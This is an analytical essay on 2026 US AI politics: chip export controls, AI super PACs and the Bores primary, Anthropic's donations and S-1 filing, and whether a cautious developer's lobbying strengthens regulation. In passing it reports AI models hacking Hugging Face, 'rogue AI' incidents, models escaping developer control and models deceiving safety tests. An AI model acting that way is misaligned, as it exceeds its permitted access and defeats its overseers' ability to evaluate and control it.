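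Huang argued in 2025 that the controls had failed because they encouraged China to develop its own chips. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the controls do give China that incentive, which is one reason the MATCH Act's sponsors want to restrict chipmaking machines too.

### Whether controls help or hinder a halt

Some pessimists value chip controls mainly because they could extend America's lead. If China's best developers are a year behind instead of six months, American companies could pause for longer without being overtaken.

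Others care more about monitoring, because a halt is enforceable only if inspectors can find the chips. MIRI's suggested path starts with chip tracking. By May, the bureau had approved enough H200-class chips for about 55,000 clusters of 16, roughly the size above which MIRI's draft agreement requires monitoring. Every chip sold without a record of its destination would make an eventual inspection harder. Location checks and the new duty to identify end users would give governments practice at keeping such records.

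The opposing view starts from the purpose that supporters give for the controls. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott says that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing is not an option. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Pessimists have a further worry about Amodei's 2025 essay, which suggested that America might make its lead permanent by using AI to build better AI, the process they most want to prevent.

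In Carlsmith's stag hunt, each country holds back only if it expects the other to. A Chinese official who hears that America intends to win has less reason to expect American restraint, and more reason to build a chip industry that American inspectors can't see. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

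But controls and diplomacy seem able to coexist. That same week, Trump's administration issued the remote-access rule on the day he left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. Governments can also bargain with controls. In late 2025 the United States suspended a rule extending its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, while China suspended new limits on rare earths. And politicians can support controls without wanting to race. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, told the December hearing that she also wants to rein in AI development at home.

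The monitoring argument also has a weakness, because the Chip Security Act would track only chips that leave the United States. A halt would also have to cover the American data centres where companies train most frontier models, and China would be unlikely to accept a system that exempted its main rival. The same signed replies could work in Virginia as well as in Malaysia, but Congress would have to pass a rule requiring them in the United States, which would bind Anthropic.

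## Election money and paid lobbying

A company can spend money to influence American policy in several ways. It can pay dues to a trade association, as Anthropic did until it left ITI over chip controls. It can hire lobbyists, and its staff can pool donations in a political action committee (PAC) that gives to candidates. It can also fund outside groups. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it helps. A 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit, may campaign on issues and do some election work. The public learns much more about some of these channels than others.

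| Channel | What it must disclose | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbyists | Quarterly spending, the subjects and bills, and which chambers or agencies they contacted | Which side they took and whom they met |
| Trade associations | The same, for the association as a whole | Which members wanted its position |
| Company PACs | Donors above $200 and every gift to a candidate | Very little |
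| Super PACs | Donors above $200 and spending for or against each candidate | Who funded a donor that is itself a non-profit or a company |
| 501(c)(4) non-profits | Yearly finances, and spending on election advertising | Usually, the donors |

Anthropic and OpenAI each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta reported about $26 million. These totals include every subject a company lobbied on, so Meta's also covers issues such as privacy and child safety.

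### When an association and its member disagree

The clearest conflict between a developer and its own association is over the chip bills. Anthropic supported bills that ITI worked against while Anthropic's dues helped fund it.

Google's case is different because it rarely endorsed the rules its associations opposed. When CCIA and INCOMPAS fought state AI laws, Google either agreed with them or stayed silent. A company can use an association to oppose a popular bill without doing so in its own name, but outsiders can seldom tell whether a silent member asked for the opposition or merely tolerated it.

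### Two rival networks

Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC, launched in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had built a huge fund to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, which is also the position of those who favour preempting state laws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the group planned to spend $125 million in 2026.

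OpenAI writes in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has visibility into its operations, and that no outside group speaks for the company. That may well be true of the company, but Brockman also signed the White House accord on OpenAI's behalf, so his donations are reasonable evidence of what at least one of its leaders wants.

Public First launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its founders are the former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, the president of ARI. Its super PACs support candidates, and its non-profit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By then, the two networks had together raised over $200 million, based on their own totals in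 CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). This suggests that Leading the Future had raised more.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Each gift was more than six times what the company had spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The first reports, including Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026), wrongly said that the February money would back candidates. In July Anthropic (2026) stated that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any election.

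The restriction matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can still raise the amount that Public First Action may spend on elections from other donations. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that, under tax rules, election work can't be the primary activity of a 501(c)(4). People usually take this to mean that it must stay below half of the group's spending. On that reading, if Public First Action spent all $40 million of Anthropic's money on education, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. Transformer cautions that the group may have to keep its election spending well below half.

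Anthropic's staff face no such restriction when they give their own money. In May, Amodei gave the Public First super PAC $1 million that it could spend for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Gifts from five employees brought the total above $2.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The company also set up AnthroPAC in April, which gives directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily and can legally give up to $5,000 each per year.

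Co-founder Tom Brown's gifts look more like an attempt to gain access. He gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, which works to elect Republican senators whatever they think about AI. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, notes that Brown had not previously given to Republicans and that the change coincided with Anthropic's efforts to improve relations with the Trump administration. Brown's $5,300 for Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee fits the company's policy aims better, since she had helped defeat the ban on state AI laws.

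### The primary that Alex Bores lost

The two networks fought hardest over one seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran in the 23 June Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district. The seat is so safely Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress.

By 19 February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages against Bores, and Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The balance had reversed by 17 June, when Brown and colleagues reported that Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million through a subsidiary, while groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million for Bores. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic,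 had pledged another $3.5 million.

The two networks ultimately spent $21.3 million on this one candidate, according to Sledge's calculation from federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). That was 42% of everything they spent on primaries. InternetUA gives a total above $29 million for the race, probably because it also counts other groups.

Leading the Future said it opposed Bores over who should regulate AI, and his backers presented him as the candidate who favoured safety rules. Bores made the spending an issue, warning that it would deter other legislators from regulating the industry. His past work for Palantir was also a weakness, though it had little to do with the RAISE Act. He said he quit over the company's work on immigration enforcement. Lonsdale, who was helping to pay for the campaign against him, had co-founded Palantir.

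Micah Lasher won, according to media projections reported in *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (Strauss, 2026). By mid-June, the AI money supporting Bores exceeded the AI money against him, so his defeat can't simply be attributed to industry spending. Lasher also had local advantages, having once worked for the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. The early attacks may have hurt Bores in ways that later support couldn't repair, or they may have made a little-known assemblyman famous. Bores told Sledge that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

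A campaign like this is also meant to frighten other legislators, but any such effect was hard to see that summer. Within about six weeks of the primary, the Massachusetts Senate voted for evaluations every 120 days, and six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act. But legislators who quietly decided not to write a bill would leave no record of it.

### The November results

After New York, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, mostly in safe seats, and still reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure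 rules.

Money spent in safe seats makes a super PAC look more powerful than it is. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with Fairshake, which boasted of backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White found that most of the crypto and AI money spent in races where it could have made a difference went to losing candidates.

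The AI super PACs' largest general election bet failed in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had an interest in saying so, and many Republicans lost that night for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes voters' anger about data centres as a real factor in key races, and Democrats won both chambers.

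For the lesser-evil case, this means the next Congress may be readier to regulate AI mainly because of a public backlash that no developer paid for. Anthropic builds data centres too, so some of that anger is aimed at companies like it. Public First may have helped individual candidates, but nothing in the results suggests its money changed who controls Congress.

### What Anthropic told its investors

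On 26 October, ten days after its draft bill leaked, Anthropic published its plans to sell shares to the public. A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in such a filing, so its statements there deserve more weight than those in a blog post. But lawyers use the risk section to list many things that might go wrong, partly to protect the company if they do.

In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also describes its support for regulation as a business risk. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes several of these passages. Anthropic expects to keep advocating rules that could raise its costs, restrict its products and slow its growth. It specifically mentions rules on using AI to speed up AI development, which it says would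 apply to Anthropic itself. It also warns that regulators could use its disclosures to treat it more strictly than less open competitors.

Anthropic says its political risks include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It doesn't promise investors that it will become less outspoken.

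Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone, beyond accepting embedded evaluators, and that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Anthropic took some small steps alone a month later, including the 14-day wait. But if Mowshowitz is right about the business plan, the company is asking for legal limits on the process it has told investors it needs. Those limits would also bind its rivals, so they would threaten its growth more than its competitive position.

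Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors can therefore defend supporting a law even if it lowers profits. The duty doesn't require them to do so, however, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

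Who controls Anthropic matters more than its legal form. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. New shareholders will therefore find it hard to make Anthropic drop its support for regulation, but a pessimist counting on that support depends largely on the seven founders not changing their minds.

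### How much the gifts cost Anthropic

The two gifts are large for political donations but tiny for Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion, of which $40 million is about 0.03%. At its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, Anthropic takes in $40 million in a little over five hours. The amount alone is therefore weak evidence of what the company would sacrifice.

The political damage could be much greater. Anthropic funded opponents of preemption while the president was demanding it, and the government had already shown it could take the company's best model off the market. But Anthropic's worst clash with the administration, the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, is a separate dispute. Nobody can say how much of the administration's hostility the donations caused, or whether Anthropic would have avoided it by being quieter.

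In return, Anthropic could gain influence over what the rules contain. A member of Congress who won with Public First's help may listen more closely when Anthropic's lobbyists explain which evaluators or thresholds would work, even if Anthropic asks for nothing improper. A non-profit that has received $40 million from one company may also hesitate to criticise it.

Yet Carson was an odd choice if Anthropic wanted someone to repeat its own positions. He was already fighting preemption when Anthropic made its second gift, so the company funded the defence of state AI laws in the same year that it drafted a bill to override the main ones. The gifts are good evidence that Anthropic wants more regulation than Leading the Future's donors do, but they don't show how strict a law it would accept.

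## Whether a cautious developer's lobbying strengthens or weakens the law

A company that sincerely wants more regulation can still leave the law weaker than legislators would have made it on their own, or it can help pass a bill that would otherwise have failed. Nobody can observe what American legislatures would have done without Anthropic, so the best available test is to list the ways its lobbying could have helped or hurt and check each against what happened.

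### How it can strengthen a bill

Few legislators employ anyone who has trained a model, so if every developer tells them a rule is unworkable, they can't easily check. Once one developer says it can comply, the others have to explain why they can't. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 as a big win for Wiener that might help persuade Newsom. In Massachusetts, Anthropic's support for frequent evaluations turned a dispute between the state and the industry into one between developers, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* presented it that way.

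Amodei's own account limits how much credit Anthropic can take for this. In the December post that 凤凰网 translated, he says Wiener had to compromise on SB 53 so that at least one other large AI company, which he doesn't name, would not oppose it. If he is right, Anthropic's support was not enough to pass even a mild bill, and the terms depended on whichever large rival was easiest to satisfy. That would weaken the lesser-evil case, which depends on legislators following the careful leader. Anthropic is now so much larger that both its support and its objections may count for more in 2027.

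A developer can also improve a bill's details. Amodei argues that training and releasing models has taught Anthropic how a rule would work in practice, including any perverse incentives it would create. For example, a law that made companies report every failed safety test would give them a reason to test less. Such advice is valuable, but legislators have to take much of it on trust, as they did when Anthropic questioned the 10^26 threshold without giving figures for its own models.

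A company can show that a rule is feasible by voluntarily doing what the rule would require. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it could point to the framework and model reports it was already publishing, which made it hard to argue that such disclosure was impossible. But a company can demonstrate only what it has chosen to do. If it waits 14 days, for example, it hasn't shown that a 90-day wait is feasible.

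Finally, a cautious developer might change its rivals' positions. In the essay Anthropic released in June 2026, Amodei wrote that he was encouraged to see other companies "come around" to views Anthropic had held for years. OpenAI's record partly supports this. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, asked for relief from state laws in 2025 and supported the Illinois audits in 2026. However, it asked California for a stronger law only after its own models had hacked Hugging Face, and the hack probably influenced it more than Anthropic's example did.

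Amodei also says that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support moving from disclosure to tests and audits that could block a release. This is true of companies' 2026 proposals, but Altman and Microsoft both endorsed licensing in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller. OpenAI then abandoned the idea, which shows that rivals can also move away from strict rules.

### How it can weaken one

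Legislators may assume that the most safety-minded company is asking for the strictest rules anyone could reasonably want. A senator who proposes something stricter then looks extreme, because even Anthropic hasn't asked for it. Mowshowitz objected to the leaked draft partly for this reason, since he thought it would anchor later negotiations.

So far, legislators and officials have gone beyond Anthropic's requests fairly often. California kept several parts of SB 1047 that the company wanted removed. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt a training run, a power Anthropic's framework doesn't include. California's officials recommended a cap on recursive self-improvement before Amodei asked for a waiting period. Anthropic's position therefore isn't a firm upper limit on what they propose, although nobody can know how many legislators asked for less because Anthropic had.

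A developer's amendments can also remove the parts of a bill that would have constrained it most. In 2024 Anthropic helped remove from SB 1047 most of the fines that California could have imposed before any harm occurred, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. None of the three state laws enacted since lets a state fine a developer simply because its safety plan is poor. The 2024 compromise may not have caused this, since the industry fought such fines everywhere, but the compromise made the fines harder to defend as a reasonable minimum.

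Another danger is that people will treat a weak law as sufficient because a company known for caution endorsed it. Anthropic can't fairly be accused of encouraging this with SB 53, which Amodei says the company always described as a beginning. But a company doesn't control how others use the laws it supports. OpenAI cited the Illinois act, which Anthropic had backed, as a reason for Massachusetts to go no further. If Congress had made that act a federal ceiling, Massachusetts could not have passed a stricter law.

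### A model of compromise

A simple model with illustrative numbers can show which assumptions matter most. Suppose a bill's strength runs from 0 to 10, and its value is its strength multiplied by its chance of becoming law.

A bill of strength 8 with a 5% chance of passing has an expected value of 8 × 0.05 = 0.4. If a company persuades the sponsor to reduce the strength to 5, and this raises the chance to 30%, the amended bill is worth 5 × 0.30 = 1.5. The original would be better only if its chance of passing exceeded 1.5 ÷ 8, or about 19%. Compromise is easy to justify on these assumptions, because the amended bill would beat the original with any chance above 8%.

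But this calculation treats a law of strength 5 as five-eighths as useful as one of strength 8. If preventing catastrophe takes rules of strength 8 or more, the amended bill can help only by leading to a stronger law, while the original still offers a 5% chance of safety. To match that, the amended bill, once enacted, would need at least a one in six chance (5% ÷ 30%) of leading to a strong enough law in time.

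That figure assumes that a defeat ends the matter. In reality, legislators try again, and what they can achieve depends partly on what the first attempt left behind. Let *f* be the chance that a strong law follows after the original bill fails, and *s* the chance that one follows after the amended bill passes. Suppose also that a strong law has a 5% chance of following if the amended bill fails. The two strategies are equally good when

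0.05 + 0.95 × *f* = 0.30 × *s* + 0.70 × 0.05

The table solves this for three views of what a defeated strong bill does.

| Effect of the defeat | *f* | *s* needed for compromise to be as good |
|---|---|---|
| Creates lasting opposition to regulation | 2% | 11% |
| Makes no difference | 5% | 21% |
| Puts strong rules on the agenda | 15% | 53% |

Someone who thinks a failed strong bill makes later regulation harder to pass should therefore accept a compromise even if it has only a modest chance of leading to stronger law. They should require a much higher chance if they think the failure would instead educate legislators.

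A federal bill that preempts state laws can weaken regulation even if it is stronger than the current state laws, because the states might have passed stronger laws on their own. Suppose state laws have a strength of 3, and Congress is considering a bill of strength 4 that would replace them and has a 50% chance of passing. If the states would otherwise have stayed at 3, the bill raises the expected strength from 3 to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. But if they would have reached 5 on their own, the bill lowers it from 5 to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5.

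The bill's chance of passing changes the size of its expected effect, but not whether that effect is good or bad. A ceiling of 4 helps if the states would have stayed below 4 and hurts if they would have gone above it. A federal floor of 4 does no harm in either case. If safety requires 8, a ceiling of 4 also leaves Congress as the only legislature that could reach it.

The model leaves out the benefits of uniformity. In *Reason*'s collection of replies to Amodei, a critic named Mittelsteadt argued that fifty state transparency laws might "actually make models less legible". Fifty different reports on one AI model could confuse people, which is a good argument for a common reporting format but a weaker one for stopping states from requiring audits.

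### Where Amodei and his critics disagree

Amodei says Anthropic has always sought the strongest law it thought achievable. In the model's terms, he puts the original SB 1047's chance of passing at about zero, so any compromise that could realistically pass was better. He also thinks *f* was low, because he believes overreach in 2024 strengthened the coalition that fought regulation for the next two years. He thinks *s* is high, because SB 53 made it possible to push for stronger bills in other states.

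His June essay explains the reasoning. He wrote that disclosure laws and similar measures were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible, and that they would also reveal which risks were real so later laws could target them. By his account, Anthropic was mostly on the defensive in 2025 and much of 2026 and did most of its work in private. He believes parts of the government were hostile to the company partly because it was willing to fight.

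When Calvin challenged Anthropic's record in October, Amodei replied that the company was "not the limiting factor" in the strength of SB 53, according to the text Mowshowitz reprinted. If the limiting factor was another company or a reluctant governor, Anthropic could not have made the law stronger by demanding more, but it also added less to the law than its supporters might hope.

SB 1047, though vetoed, seems to have both provoked opponents and contributed to later laws. OpenAI singled out the bill in its 2025 request for protection from state laws, which fits Amodei's theory of a backlash, although hundreds of other state bills also gave the industry reasons to seek preemption. But the veto also led to SB 53, and Newsom revived some of the defeated bill's ideas in 2026.

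Amodei's argument is much weaker for the leaked federal draft. By October 2026 the FRONTIER Act already had Republican sponsors and gave the government more power than the draft did. If the House bill had a strength of 6 and Anthropic's draft had a strength of 5, the draft would have needed a chance of passing one-fifth higher to be equally good, such as 12% instead of 10%. Anthropic has not shown that its draft was that much more likely to pass. Hashim argues that the politics had also changed since the House bill was introduced, because a summer of incidents with rogue AI had made safety more prominent and stronger state laws were on the way. He thinks Anthropic's compromise was suited to the earlier politics and could have prevented a better law.

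The House bill's history suggests that holding out for a better text can work. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock works, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It said the draft would be an excellent first step with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The sponsors then narrowed the preemption clause, and Bullock praised the result. But the House bill has not passed, and holding out achieves little if no bill becomes law.

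Better political forecasts can't settle some of this disagreement. Mowshowitz writes that a company can be the best available and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic looks very good to anyone who believes its kind of careful work can solve the problem, and much less good to anyone who thinks the problem is harder. In the model, these people disagree about whether strength 5 prevents anything, so they could agree on every probability and still reach opposite conclusions about Anthropic.

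### How weak laws developed in other industries

The value of *s* is partly a historical question. American regulation offers several cases in which a weak law came first.

| Industry | Weaker law | Stronger law | Gap | What helped to bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 1906: honest labels | 1938: evidence of safety before sale | 32 years | A toxic medicine killed more than 100 people |
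| Medicines | 1938: evidence of safety before sale | 1962: federal approval, with proof that the drug works | 24 years | Thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad |
| Company accounts | 1934: outside audits by a profession that policed itself | 2002: a national board to inspect auditors | 68 years | Frauds at Enron and WorldCom |
| Cigarettes | 1965: a warning label | 2009: federal regulation of the product | 44 years | Decades of lawsuits and medical evidence |
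| Chemicals | 1976: limited powers over chemicals already on sale | 2016: compulsory reviews and an easier test for restrictions | 40 years | State laws that manufacturers wanted to replace |

Medicines offer the most encouraging example. The 1938 law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) block a new drug, but a company could sell it if the agency didn't object within a set period. The 1962 law replaced this with licensing. The weaker law was also useful in the meantime, because FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey used it to keep thalidomide off the American market while she waited for better evidence.

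The history of chemical regulation is evidence against Amodei's view that having to satisfy a court tends to make an agency stricter. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos, but two years later a federal court overturned most of the ban because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option. For the next quarter of a century, the agency barely used its power to ban chemicals.

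Cigarette regulation shows how a federal ceiling can preserve a weak rule. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission had planned to require a blunt warning about cancer and death on packets and in advertisements. Congress instead required a milder label on packets alone and barred anyone else from requiring a different one. It later extended the ban to state limits on cigarette advertising, and the Supreme Court relied on that ban in 2001 to strike down Massachusetts's rules on outdoor cigarette advertisements near schools. States could still regulate smoking through cigarette taxes and indoor smoking bans. A ceiling on frontier safety rules would leave them fewer alternatives, because a tax or a rule on where people use a model would do little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

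Philip Morris's support for the 2009 tobacco law is the closest parallel to Anthropic's strategy. Philip Morris was the largest American cigarette company, and its main rivals opposed federal regulation. Critics suspected that the law's advertising limits would protect the company's leading brands. The law gave the FDA substantial authority over cigarettes but did not let it ban them or reduce their nicotine to zero. Philip Morris's support probably helped the law pass, and the law left the company's main business intact.

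Federal minimum standards have generally worked better for states that want to go further. The Center for American Progress offers the Clean Air Act as a model, because it sets a federal baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections. But the federal government can still block stronger state rules under such a law. In June 2025, Trump signed resolutions cancelling California's permission to enforce its strictest car rules.

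In a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted, Cimino defended Anthropic's draft with two precedents for preemption, nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. They support his claim that preemption is normal. In both cases, though, Congress paired limits on state rules with a requirement that companies get federal approval before operating a reactor or selling a device. Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws without requiring anyone's approval.

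These cases are well known rather than randomly chosen, and people tend to forget weak laws that led nowhere. In each case a stronger law eventually passed, but it took 24 to 68 years, and most of the changes followed harm that the public could see. AI law has moved faster. Illinois required audits less than a year after California required disclosure. But a pessimist who expects a catastrophe within a few years can't rely on a process that has usually taken decades.

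### Critics who reject rules led by companies

Some critics think no developer should have such a large part in writing the rules, so they consider it a mistake to ask whether Anthropic bargains well. Noah (2026) wrote in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that Trump was a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't supply the solution.

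Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, makes the case in more detail in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says. But he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic, and thinks Amodei's September proposals all benefited the company. In particular, Amodei wanted the government to make every developer adopt testing practices that Anthropic already had.

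Karpf's best argument is about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks have those supervisors because the government requires them and can impose severe penalties. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for $80,000 would probably end up applying to Anthropic. If the company's funders paid a matching salary instead, the evaluator would depend on them. Karpf thinks the result would resemble the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts.

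This is a serious problem for a voluntary scheme, but a law could solve it by funding evaluators through a fee on all developers and barring those evaluators from joining a company they had recently examined. In November, Amodei asked for embedded evaluators to be required by law, which answers part of the objection. Karpf's broader claim, that Anthropic supports only rules that give it an advantage, goes too far. The company opposed a liability shield in Illinois that would have protected it, and the Massachusetts evaluations would apply to it as strictly as to OpenAI.

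Karpf would rather see the government act without waiting for the industry's proposals. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already enforce the law against AI companies far more aggressively. Stronger enforcement would avoid giving Anthropic a veto over the terms. But consumer law mostly deals with deception and harm to customers, so it might not cover a dangerous model that a company never sells.

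Many conservatives also suspect self-dealing. The Decoder reported in its account of the SB 53 dispute that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and of harming start-ups with exaggerated warnings. The charge about start-ups doesn't fit SB 53 well, because most of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that companies did not invent their warnings about AI to win favourable rules. He points out that their leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to protect, and he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't settle whether a particular clause is self-serving.

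Another conservative objection concerns the government's competence. In The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), Geoffrey Douglas asks who would benefit most from Amodei's rules, and why officials would judge safety any better than the people who build the models. He quotes Amodei's admissions that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests and that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside them. Douglas adds that aviation and drug regulators have decades of experience with crashes and side effects, while an AI regulator would have nothing comparable.

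Douglas is right that a new agency would start with little expertise, which is a good reason to doubt that evaluations alone can make AI safe. That doesn't mean developers should decide for themselves, because they face the same deceptive models and have more to gain from releasing them. If neither companies nor officials can tell whether a very powerful model is safe, a pessimist would conclude that nobody should build it yet.
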